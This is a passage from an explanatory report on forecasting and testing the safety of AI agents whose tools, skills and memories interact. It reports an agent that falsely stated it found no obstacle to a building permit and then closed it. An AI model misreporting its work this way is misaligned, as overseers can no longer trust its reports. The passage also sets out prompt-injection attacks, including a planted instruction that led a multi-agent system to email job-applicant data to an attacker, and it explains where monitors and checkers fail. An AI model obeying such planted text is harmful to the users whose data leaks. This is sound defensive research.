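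Results from one kind of planted content also poorly predicted results from another. The unsafe rate across all pairings was 98.7% when hidden instructions came from an added skill, but 46.5% when they came through an outside tool service. The tasks were different, which may explain part of the gap, but a developer who had tested only the tool service would have thought the pairings far safer.

### What separate results can still tell a forecaster

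Separate test results are quite useful if a forecaster has good reason to think that the components behave the same way together as they do alone. The sum of the failure rates is then an upper limit on the chance that a run fails, however the failures are correlated. For example, if a run has five steps that each fail 0.1% of the time, at most 0.5% of runs fail. Over hundreds of steps, the sum soon becomes too large to be informative.

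The same limit helps explain why a forecast failed. If the measured combined rate is clearly above the sum of accurately measured separate rates, the components must have behaved differently together or gained an ability that neither had alone. If it is below the sum, correlation alone may explain the result, but the components' behaviour could also have changed.

For harms that can be averaged, a forecaster who knows how a component performs in its best and worst states can limit the error even when the mix of states changes. But nobody can infer from a pass in one state how the component would perform in an untested one.

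Combining parts sometimes lowers the risk. Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in about nine of 750 runs with the acting skill alone and in none with both skills, perhaps because a specific target made the danger easier to recognize. In another of Xie and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 approved 9.5% of risky requests after reading unrelated text and 7.1% after reading a description of the task. The differences are small, and most models moved the other way, so they show only that a forecaster can't assume extra context always adds risk.

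Adding a second check is a more dependable way to lower risk. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two reviewers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If both must accept a claim, they let through 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent. In the worst case, when they share as many errors as possible, they let through 5%, the same as the better reviewer alone.

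That guarantee depends on each check staying as strict as it was alone. The guarantee failed in Xie and colleagues' marketplace experiment, where most of the models almost always installed harmful software once a review skill had endorsed it. If the models had stayed as careful as before, even a reviewer that approved everything would have added no risk.

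## When is testing the parts enough?

Testing the parts is enough when every component passes a test for a property that still holds after other components have run. Doing no harm from a clean start isn't such a property, but control engineers and computer scientists have found several that are, and a tester can check each of them one component at a time.

### One measure of danger for every component

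A "switched system" is a machine that changes between several rules of motion, as a car does when it changes gear. In *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems*, Liberzon and Morse (1999) distinguish between asking whether such a system settles down under every possible sequence of switches and asking whether it does so under certain useful kinds of sequence. Even if each rule is stable by itself, the system can fail to settle down under some sequences.

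Suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the system is safe when both are close to zero. Component A turns (x, y) into (2y, 0), and component B turns it into (0, 2x). Either component alone brings every state to zero within two steps. For example, A takes (1, 1) to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0). But if the state starts at (1, 0) and the components alternate, beginning with B, it goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8), (16, 0), so x quadruples every two steps.

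The joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth per step that any sequence can produce. *Stability Analysis of Switched Linear Systems with Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) gives a theorem that a system like this one goes to zero under every sequence if and only if its joint spectral radius is below 1. Here the radius is 2. If both 2s in the matrices were 0.9, the radius would be 0.9, and no sequence would be dangerous.

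The joint spectral radius is hard to compute in general, so engineers often look for a common Lyapunov function instead, a measure of danger that every component reduces from every state except zero. In the 0.9 version, the distance from (x, y) to (0, 0) is one such function, because each component shortens it by at least 10%.

In the original version, each component reduces only its own measure. A always lowers x² + 5y², and B always lowers 5x² + y². But from (0, 1), A moves the state to (2, 0), which lowers A's measure from 5 to 4 and raises B's from 1 to 20. Someone who tested A using only A's measure would see steady improvement.

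*Stability of switched systems* (Liberzon, Hespanha and Morse) gives an algebraic condition under which a common measure must exist. In the simplest case, the components are all stable and the order in which they run makes no difference. Any long run then gives the same result as one that uses each component in a single block, and at least one block is long enough to bring the state close to zero.

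The other remedy is to switch less often. If A and B each had to run for at least two steps in a row, the state would reach zero after the first two steps and stay there. In general, stable components can take turns safely if each runs long enough to outweigh any growth the switch causes. In the earlier logging example, the log publisher would have to run at least six times in a row to make up for the ten minutes lost on its first step.

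A similar idea works for harms that benefits can offset. We can assign every state a numerical score. If each component's expected harm plus the expected change in score it causes is zero or less from every state, no order of steps can do net harm in the long run. The score changes along a run cancel, except for the difference between the scores of the first and last states.

This is less strict than requiring every component to be safe in every state. A component may do harm in a bad state if the component that created that state did enough good to offset the harm. In the logging example, the troubleshooter saves one minute, so its penalty for leaving detailed logging on can be at most one minute. The publisher loses ten minutes when it finds that setting, so it needs a credit of at least ten. The penalty and the credit must be equal, so no value works. If changing the passwords took only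 half a minute, a value of one minute would work, and the assistant could run the two components in any order.

### Conditions that every component preserves

For harms that nobody can undo, we can use an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every component preserves. It then stays true throughout the run, whatever order the components run in.

For the office assistant, a useful invariant would be "no folder open to all staff contains salaries". The publisher takes material only from open folders, so it can't publish the payroll while this invariant holds. The reader preserves the invariant because it saves its summary in a closed folder, but the settings editor breaks it by opening that folder. A tester could discover this with the settings editor alone, by asking it to open a closed folder that contains salaries.

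The settings editor would fail that test even though nobody outside the company had seen anything. The test is stricter than an ordinary component test, much as McCullough's restrictiveness was stricter than the secrecy property that failed to compose. It must also cover every state in which the invariant is true, including states the component would never produce by itself. But the number of checks grows only with the number of components, not with the number of pairs or sequences.

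An invariant can even deal with joint prerequisites, although each component then has to take account of what the others have done. If two harmless capabilities together give a forbidden one, the invariant is that the agent never has both, so a component must check for the second before it acquires the first. Spera contrasts the theorem on unsafe combinations with older work on verification, because in the theorem both components keep their guarantees and the system still fails. That is true of a guarantee about what each component can reach alone. It wouldn't be true of a promise never to complete the pair. (When every rule has a single prerequisite, no such promise is necessary.)

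### What a component requires and what it promises

Often no single condition suits every component. Computer scientists then write an assume-guarantee contract for each one, which states what must be true when the component starts (the assumption) and what must be true when it finishes (the guarantee). They test each component by running it from every kind of state that meets its assumption and checking that its guarantee holds at the end. To combine components, they check that each one's guarantee satisfies the assumption of the one that runs next.

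The contracts for the logging example could look like this:

| Component | Requires | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooter | Nothing | The fault is fixed, and detailed logging is on |
| Log publisher | The logs contain no passwords | The logs are online, and logging is brief |

The troubleshooter's guarantee doesn't meet the publisher's requirement, so comparing their contracts reveals the problem before anyone runs the assistant. Developers could change the troubleshooter so that it always leaves logging on brief, or add a third component that removes passwords from the logs before publication. With the first repair, both components behave together as they did alone, so the forecast of 1.5 minutes saved per step is correct.

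The requirement "logging is set to brief" would be easier to check than "the logs contain no passwords", but it might not be enough. If someone switched to brief logging a minute ago, older entries could still contain passwords.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the reader guarantees that it will save salaries only in closed folders and record where, as long as the list of closed folders is accurate. The settings editor guarantees that it will keep the list accurate, as long as the reader has recorded where the salaries are. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport showed in "Composing Specifications" (1993) that such circular reasoning can be valid for guarantees that something bad will never happen. It is valid if each component can break its guarantee only after the other has broken one, because then neither can be the first to fail.

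Testing the parts separately isn't enough for promises that something good will eventually happen. If a reviewer promises to approve a page once the publisher has submitted it, and the publisher promises to submit it once the reviewer has approved it, both can keep their promises without ever acting, and the page may never be approved or submitted.

A contract covers only the interactions that somebody thought of. In "Composing Safe Systems" (2011), John Rushby therefore combines two methods. Partitioning removes unintended interactions by letting components affect one another only through known channels. Verification then checks the intended interactions, which requires designers to work out what each component assumes about the others.

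### Chains of learned sub-policies

Contracts can include probabilities and apply to behaviour that an AI system has learned. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, trained separate sub-policies by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Each sub-policy has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. Its contract requires it to reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p, whichever entry state it starts from. One sub-policy can follow another if every exit state of the first is an entry state of the second.

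For a chain of sub-policies, the chance of completing the whole task is then at least the product of their values of p. The values can be multiplied because each p is a lower limit that holds for every state in which its sub-policy can start, whatever ran before it.

Neary and colleagues tested this in a simulated labyrinth with lava in some of its rooms. The system had to reach the goal with at least 95% probability, even though 10% of its actions went wrong at random. The shortest route led through the lava rooms, but one sub-policy on that route needed a 97% success rate and reached only 88% after 500,000 training steps. The planning method then chose a longer route without lava, trained the five sub-policies it needed, and met the 95% target. Its forecasts closely matched the complete system's success rates throughout training.

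Another experiment used four labyrinths built from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the system already had a tested sub-policy for every room on its route. Those earlier tests were enough to verify that it would meet the target, without taking any steps in the fourth labyrinth.

The guarantee depends on accurate estimates of p, though. The theorem requires the success rate from the worst entry state, but the experiments in the first labyrinth measured the average over 300 runs from randomly chosen entry states. Five sub-policies in a row also need success rates of about 99% each to reach 95% together, and even 300 runs without a failure barely rule out a failure rate above 1%.

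The researchers also had an entry state that a program can check exactly, because in a labyrinth it is a position and a direction or speed. Developers of office agents lack this advantage. The team later demonstrated the framework on a wheeled robot in *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

### Isolation and labels in language-model agents

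For agents that run on language models, the most developed contracts concern where information may go. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies five boundaries where developers can isolate parts of a system, such as those between an agent and its tools or between two agents. It argues that ordinary software should enforce these boundaries, because a model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Complete isolation would guarantee that the independence assumption holds, but components that share nothing can't do much together. Most systems therefore let data pass between components and attach labels to it.

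Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present such a system, called FIDES. Every piece of data has a label for whether its source is trusted and another for who may read it. New data inherits the stricter labels of everything that went into it. If Ann, Bill and Carl may read one document, and Bill, Carl and Dora may read another, only Bill and Carl may read a summary of both. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks two main rules:

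- The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data didn't influence the decision.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

In the office, the reader's summary would inherit the payroll's label, so the publisher couldn't put it online even after the settings editor had opened the folder. The protection no longer depends on the order of steps or on how the model interprets the request.

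The drawback is that labels spread. Once the assistant has read the payroll, everything it writes might carry the payroll's label, even the canteen menu. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". FIDES limits it by hiding untrusted data from the main model, which sees only a placeholder that it can pass to tools. A second model without tools can read the hidden text and answer questions about it. Policies can let the main model act on a yes-or-no answer, because one word leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

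Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in content the agent will read. An ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 of them. With FIDES and its rules, none succeeded. With the hiding but not the rules, 21 did. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
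|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Rules, nothing hidden | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES (rules and hiding) | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The average completion rate, weighted by the number of tasks, fell from about 82% without rules to 52% with FIDES. Some of that loss comes from the model's difficulty with placeholders. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

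The researchers got this zero with labels that were right for these attacks by design, because they labelled a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing what attackers will try. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If an agent books a room whenever a confidential email mentions a merger, someone who sees the booking can guess what the email was about.

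A drop in completed tasks may be the wrong measure of how much security rules limit an agent, because many agents already stop to ask a person before any consequential action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared agents by how much they can do without asking. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24% of tasks unaided, and FIDES completed 50%. Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59%. It gives the model the rules so that the model can take them into account when planning. Prudentia can also ask a person to approve a piece of data once, so an email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten.

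### When secure agents pass messages

CaMeL, a system from 2025, has a similar design. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted content while the program runs. In tests of single agents, CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025).

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether a group of agents is secure if each member uses CaMeL. They told a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an attacker's address. The coordinator put the resulting summary into its message to a third agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it wrote a program that sent the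 data to both Julie and the attacker.

In contract terms, CaMeL requires the user's request to be trustworthy, but the coordinator didn't guarantee that. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by requiring agents to send instructions and data separately, and by having a program block any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data keeps its labels as it passes from one agent to the next.

In tests of five models on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately, and 0.0% with the extra rule. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% reflects only about nine successful attacks out of 4,745, all of which exploited this gap. But the benchmark's attackers hadn't designed their instructions to exploit it, and an attacker who knew about the gap would probably succeed more often.

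On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average, and the boundary rule lowered it by another 3.2. The losses were smaller for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, at 13.4 points from CaMeL and 0.85 from the boundary rule. Adding the missing clause to the contract therefore lowered the success rate much less than securing the agents did.

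Memory can create a similar gap between runs. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that FIDES erases its labels when a run ends. If the office assistant stores a line from an untrusted web page on Monday, FIDES won't mark it as untrusted on Tuesday. The contract has to cover any data kept between runs, so the labels must be saved with the data.

### Requirements about free text

A critic could reply that all these methods avoid the hardest part of the state, the text in the model's context. The publisher's contract might have to require that "nothing in the context could be mistaken for legal approval". Nobody knows how to test a model from every state that meets such a requirement, or how to recognize a state that violates it.

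Research on how influence spreads supports this objection. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) argue that untrusted text can affect an agent through paraphrase, through the decisions it prompts and through memories that resurface in later sessions. Their tool, NeuroTaint, was much better than FIDES at detecting such influence in 400 test scenarios. However, it examines records after the fact, so it can detect a leak but not prevent it.

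Developers can avoid part of the problem by having a program check requirements outside the model's context. For example, the program can check for an approval record that only the legal department can create. A review skill that writes "appears documented" then can't authorize the action. The same approach works for recipients, spending limits and file permissions, because software can check them without relying on the model's judgment.

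Such checks can also cover the order of steps and duties that come later. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extended CaMeL with a program that examines the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. They wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as "every ticket must be resolved or passed on", and one plan that broke each rule. Their program caught all seven plans. A simplified version of CaMeL's checks, which look at one tool call at a time, caught one. (They chose rules that such checks can't express, so the score doesn't show how often the difference matters.)

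Even a precise rule can fail to enforce what it was meant to. One of the seven rules requires human approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network, but the formula checks only that the agent has requested approval. In the plan that Nikolaou and colleagues use as their safe example, the agent requests approval and cuts off the computer in the next line, without checking the answer. If a human refused, the agent would still cut off the computer unless the approval tool itself stopped the run.

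Labels don't show whether a summary is accurate or whether the model understood the request. Costa and colleagues note that an email could contain an instruction for the second model to return an empty summary, which the agent would send without breaking a rule. Kolluri and colleagues say their guarantees don't cover a model's misunderstandings, so these methods can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not for every purpose.

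The earlier help-centre task, in which an agent wrote public articles from customer support records, shows this limit. If labels followed the data, every article would inherit the customers' label and the rules would block it, even if it revealed nothing about anyone. To publish any article, someone has to decide that its text no longer identifies a customer. Kolluri and colleagues leave such decisions to a person, one action at a time, because the right answer depends on the situation. If a developer gives the decision to a model, the customers' privacy again depends on how that model interprets the text.

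## How can sequences be tested without trying them all?

An agent with 20 tools can use them in 3.2 million sequences over five steps (20 to the power of 5), so no developer can test them all. Testing even one sequence takes many runs, because the same agent may behave well in one run and badly in the next. If a sequence does harm in 1% of its runs, a tester needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05).

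Suppose the tester checks only pairs of tools, in both orders, instead of five-step sequences. There are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different tools, so testing each pair 299 times takes 113,620 runs. If 40 of the pairs caused harm at the 1% rate, the tester should still expect to miss two of them.

Testers can do much better if each run tests many combinations at once, or if they have some way of knowing where to look.

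### Covering every small combination

Testers of ordinary software have a similar problem with settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. But if a fault depends on the values of only two inputs, there are 19,000 pairs of values to try. Each test covers 190 of them, one for each pair of inputs, so 100 tests would be enough if no pair were repeated. In practice some pairs are repeated, and one program covers them all in 180 tests. Covering every combination of four values takes roughly 20,000 tests.

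This approach, called combinatorial testing, relies on the assumption that faults depend on few inputs. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, researchers at NASA and the US standards agency NIST, collected evidence for it. In 109 medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have revealed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw depended on four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six.

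Results for the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft were less encouraging. Tests of all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of planning bugs, but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces.

According to NIST's *How can testing be "effectively exhaustive"?*, nearly all failures involve between one and six factors, a pattern it calls the interaction rule. An older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive". The studies include only failures that somebody noticed and could explain, so a fault that needs eight conditions might never appear in them. The medical data, for example, cover 109 of 342 software recalls because the other reports didn't give enough detail.

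For an agent, the factors could be its skills. Twenty skills that a user may or may not install make more than a million possible set-ups. Yet eight well-chosen set-ups are enough for every pair of skills to appear in all four ways: both present, neither present, and each without the other. Running each set-up 299 times takes 2,392 runs, compared with 56,810 for testing the 190 pairs one at a time. (When a run fails, the tester has to remove skills one by one to find out which of them mattered.)

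But testing pairs may not be enough. Some of the self-updating agents described earlier broke a safety rule only when three updates were active, and passed when any one or two of them were.

Text in the model's context is a bigger obstacle. For inputs with a wide range of values, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggest dividing the values into classes and testing one from each, assuming the others in the class would have the same effect. That assumption is often reasonable for a temperature or an amount of money, but it's much riskier for text, because two accurate reports from the same advisory skill can differ in tone and lead a model to different decisions.

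Combinatorial tests also ignore order. Most agents' behaviour depends on sequences of events, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that these tests may work less well for such software.

### Covering every order

Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) adapted the idea to sequences in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*. They needed it for a confidential system in which people connect several devices to a laptop. The procedure's eight steps can be ordered in 40,320 ways. About 7,000 of those orders were possible and different enough to matter, and someone had to plug in the devices by hand for each test.

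One method relies on a pattern in failure reports. According to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, the reported failures generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not necessarily right before it. One long run can therefore test the order of many pairs of events. If the first run uses all 20 tools in some order and the second uses them in reverse, every tool comes before every other tool in one of the two runs, so together they cover all 380 ordered pairs.

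Covering every order of three tools takes more work. The program generates many random orders, keeps the one that contains the most three-tool orders not yet covered, and adds its reverse. It repeats this until every three-tool order is covered. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues call the result a sequence covering array. The array has 22 orders for 20 events and only 42 for 80 events.

The table shows what this saves for 20 tools if the tester wants 299 trials of everything.

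| Tools whose order matters | Possible orders | Runs if each order gets its own test | Long orders needed | Runs with long orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 380 | 113,620 | 2 | 598 |
| 3 | 6,840 | 2,045,160 | 22 | 6,578 |
| 4 | 116,280 | 34,767,720 | 134 | 40,066 |

The long runs take more steps, at 20 each, but the tester still needs only about 12,000 steps to test pairs, instead of 227,000.

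Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues started with 12 tests for the laptop system, which covered every three-step order of seven of the steps. They had to rearrange half of the tests because a scan can't run until the application is open. The tests found several errors that no pair of steps could explain, so testing only one order and its reverse would have missed them.

Tests that run every pair of tools in both orders can still miss a failure if another tool always runs in between. In the earlier example, the troubleshooter switches on detailed logging and the log publisher then posts passwords. Suppose the agent also has a clean-up tool that sets logging back to brief. One test runs troubleshooter, clean-up, publisher, and a second runs them in reverse. Together they cover every pair in both orders, but no password leaks because the clean-up tool always runs between the other two. Tests that cover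 every three-tool order would find the leak, because they include troubleshooter, publisher, clean-up. If the agent had a second clean-up tool, those tests could miss the leak too.

Each test in a sequence covering array also includes each event exactly once. Parrondo's games need repeated switching, so a pattern such as ABB can't appear in the array. The array would also miss any harm that needs one tool to act three times. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2012) studied a more flexible approach that generates test sequences from a model of the system's states and the events that move it between them. For an agent, someone would first have to write that model. Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage*, also consider combinations of input values spread over several tests in a row.

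Agents pose a further difficulty because they choose the order of steps in use, whereas the tester dictates it in these tests. A forced sequence can show how tools affect one another's files and settings, but not whether the agent would ever take those steps. It also fills the model's context with the results of 20 tools when a typical task might need five, and in the earlier arithmetic experiments, a longer task could by itself make a model less accurate.

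### Starting from the states that real runs leave behind

A covering array tests orders that no agent would follow as thoroughly as common ones. The alternative is to let the agent work on realistic tasks and test its components starting from the states it produces. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the whole agent, and save the state before every step, including files, permissions, memory and the text in the model's context.
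2. For each component, draw a random sample of the saved states in which the agent was about to use it.
3. Restore each of these states, run the component for one step and score the harm.
4. Average each component's scores, then weight the averages by how often the agent used each component.

This addresses the cause of the Parrondo effect, because the saved states occur in the same proportions as when each component actually runs. For the office assistant that chooses at random between its troubleshooter and its log publisher, the forecast changes from 1.5 minutes saved per step to the correct figure of 1.5 minutes wasted.

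Replaying the states adds little to an estimate of the average, because the whole runs already contain one real step from each state. Replay is more useful when a danger is rare. Suppose one 50-step run in a hundred reaches a state in which the publisher does harm one time in ten. The harm then occurs in one run in a thousand, so a tester who only watches whole runs needs about 2,900 of them for a 94% chance of seeing it. Doing 300 runs and replaying every publishing step 30 times gives the same chance. If each run has two such steps, this takes about 33,000 steps instead of 145,000. Replaying all 50 steps of every run 30 times would take 450,000 steps, so the tester must choose which steps to replay, and those that publish, delete or pay are an obvious place to start.

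Saved states also help when a developer changes one component, because the developer can test the new version from them without a full set of new runs. This works only for a while, since the new component leaves different states for the others and the saved states gradually stop matching what the agent does.

The saved state has to include the model's context. A tester who restored the files but cleared the context could overestimate how well the agent performs, since the model in the arithmetic experiments did better with a fresh start. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, so the tester needs simulated versions of outside services.

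One-step scores can also mislead testers about what caused the harm. In the logging example, all the harm appears in the publisher's results, so the tester still has to look back through the runs to find what switched on detailed logging.

Ordinary runs may never reach a component's worst state, so a tester can also search for it. One way is to start from a saved state, change a permission, a setting or a sentence, keep the change if the component does more harm, and repeat. The worst state found gives an estimate of the component's worst case, which the earlier limit on forecast errors requires.

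A search can prove that a bad state exists, but failing to find one proves little. Changing one thing at a time misses harm that requires two changes together. For example, a password may end up in the log only when detailed logging is on and there has been a recent login. Trying all pairs of changes would find that case. The search may also turn up a state the agent can never reach, so the tester should look for a sequence that leads there before redesigning anything.

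### Checking combinations as they arise

Developers can do some of the checking while the agent is running. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who measured the failures of self-updating agents, proposed a way to do this in September 2026. Their agents accumulate versions of three kinds of component: memories, prompts or skills, and tools. With 20 versions of each kind, there are 9,200 possible combinations of two or three components of different kinds, and one new tool adds 440 more.

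The method keeps a map of which versions might affect one another. The map is a hypergraph, which means that a single link can join more than two versions. When an update arrives, a program examines the part of the map within three steps of it and proposes new links. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, then removes the implausible ones.

During a run, a monitor tracks which memories, prompts, skills and tools are active in the current decision. When all the members of a link are active, a safety checker examines the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe. The monitor skips any link with an inactive member, so its workload doesn't depend on the total number of possible combinations.

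| Benchmark | Eligible cases | Failures with no monitor | Failures when the checker examined every action | Failures with the hypergraph | Share of actions checked with the hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 1 | 2 | 33.6% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 24.6% |

With the hypergraph, at most 1.27% of the cases in any benchmark still ended in failure. That percentage slightly overstates the method's effect, since only 1.5% of the cases on Agent Security Bench failed without any monitor. The method prevented 40 of 43 failures, which is a more informative measure. It added 20 to 33 seconds per task, while checking every action added 81 to 140.

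The biggest weakness of this evidence is that the safety checker applied each benchmark's own safety criterion, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues also used to decide whether a run had failed. A company has no such criterion for its own office, so its checker would probably miss more. The experiment mainly shows that the hypergraph identifies the right moments to check.

It's also unclear how much useful work the monitor prevented. On AgentDojo, the agent did its job in 59.2% of cases with the hypergraph and 58.6% when the checker examined every action, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't report how often it succeeded in the same cases without a monitor.

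The monitor can't react to a link that isn't on the map. Qwen3-8B may discard a dangerous combination as implausible, or the relevant component may be more steps away than the program looks. On AgentDojo, the monitor missed four failures when the program looked two steps away and two when it looked three steps away. Looking four steps away prevented no more failures than looking three, but it raised the share of actions checked to 47.6%.

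The method excludes some dangers by design. Every link must join different kinds of component, so two skills that are dangerous together, like the risky pairs on ClawHub, can't form a link by themselves. The map also contains only versions of components, so it doesn't show the condition of the agent's surroundings, such as a log setting that an earlier step changed. Links can join three or more versions, but the published results cover only failures involving two updates.

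### Scoring steps and scoring whole runs

A person or program has to judge whether each tested sequence was harmful. Scoring every step takes little effort when a program can recognize forbidden actions, and it shows where the trouble began. But it can miss harm, as in the payroll leak, where saving a summary and opening a folder for comments both looked fine at the time. It can also penalize a harmless run, such as one in which an agent opens a folder by mistake and closes it before anyone looks.

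Many evaluators therefore use both. Qi and colleagues recommend measuring what happens along the way as well as the outcome. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, had a program record every call to a tool that the scenario prohibited, and then had a language model read the complete run and label it safe or unsafe. Across 12 agents, the judges labelled an average of 47.1% of runs unsafe. (A simulated user pushed the agents towards the unsafe action, so this is not a rate for ordinary work.)

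One of their runs shows why both scores are useful. An agent that handles building permits receives a summary stating that a building has passed all its inspections. It checks the records, which show that the fire-safety inspection is still pending, but it reports that it found no obstacle and closes the permit. The program detects the prohibited call that closed the permit. If the agent had stopped after its false report and a human had closed the permit because of it, there would have been no prohibited call to detect, and only a judge that compared the report with the records could have found the problem.

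*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as judges of whether a run was safe. It used 1,000 artificial runs with an average of nine turns. About half were unsafe, and people had checked every label. GPT-5.4 classified 73.7% of the runs correctly. It caught 87% of the unsafe runs but, judging by the published scores, also flagged about 40% of the safe ones as unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly flagged about 18% of the safe runs but caught only 71% of the unsafe ones.

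False alarms matter more when harm is rare. If one run in a hundred were harmful and GPT-5.4 performed as it did here, only about 2% of the runs it flagged would be harmful. In practice it would probably do better, because Li, Luo and colleagues built safe and unsafe runs in pairs from the same scenario, which makes them hard to tell apart. Newer models may also be better judges. But a good score on short runs is a poor guide to performance on longer ones. GPT-5.2 was right 90.8% of the time on R-Judge, an older collection whose runs average about five turns, and 69.0% of the time on ATBench.

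The best judges still did well when an early step led to harm much later. In a set of longer runs of this kind, GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict 96% of the time, while two weaker models, QwQ-32B and LlamaGuard4-12B, were right 10% of the time. This set appears to contain only unsafe runs, though, so the 96% doesn't measure false alarms. ATBench's runs are also short compared with those in the later ATBench-Pro, which average 49 tool calls.

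The judges were much worse at explaining what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 picked the correct source of the danger from eight categories in 33.6% of the unsafe runs. Three people who labelled a sample of 50 agreed with the official answer 84.7% of the time. ATBench doesn't label individual steps, so it can't show whether a judge would point to the right one. A correct verdict with the wrong explanation could lead a developer to change a component that was working properly.

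Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Canada, combine programs and judges in a method suited to catching subtle errors. In their example, an agent analyses Airbnb listings in New York. When asked whether average prices differ between the city's boroughs, it ran a standard statistical test but entered 5, the number of boroughs, instead of the number of listings. The code ran without errors, but the result was meaningless. Jackson and Khan use a program to check the numbers, and they ask a language model three times whether the agent's method was sound. The run passes only if the numbers are right and at least two of the three verdicts are favourable.

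Asking the judge three times reduces random error, but not errors that all three verdicts share. In a separate safety experiment by Jackson and Khan, a language model's scores differed substantially from those of a human review, and the published rates come from the human review. It takes less work to have people check a random sample of the runs a judge passed, as well as those it flagged. The passed runs are needed to estimate how much the judge misses.

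### What the rules ask for

No official text discussed here specifies how many sequences developers should test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements for evaluations, but its *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) is relevant only to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and not AI systems". The Commission describes these providers as a small number of companies with the most advanced models. A firm that builds an office assistant from someone else's model and a dozen skills is not among them, though other EU rules may apply to it.

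The chapter does cover tools in model testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), evaluations must match "the model's expected use context", and the measures it lists include adapting the model's tools and the software around it. These measures are meant to avoid underestimating what a model can do. A company could meet that aim by giving the model a good set of tools, without checking whether those tools become dangerous when used in a certain order.

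According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the law behind the code, and the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents comes closer to recommending tests of whole workflows. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises them to test agents before deployment for "overall execution accuracy, policy adherence, and tool use". It also recommends a gradual launch with continuous monitoring, because nobody can anticipate every risk. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their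 agents do.

NIST's advice on testing combinations and sequences could supply some of the detail these documents leave out, but NIST wrote it for ordinary software. Anyone who applies it to agents also has to run repeated trials and account for the text in the model's context.

IMDA's framework also describes how the pharmaceutical company MSD avoids part of the problem. MSD uses agents from several outside suppliers, each of which tests its own platform. Because the risk rises when agents take "cross platform actions which may not have been exhaustively tested", MSD keeps each supplier's agents within that supplier's software by default. Such limits can leave far fewer sequences to test. If a developer divided 20 tools into four groups of five, with no group able to affect another, and each task used a single group, the number of five-step sequences would fall from 3.2 million to 12,500.
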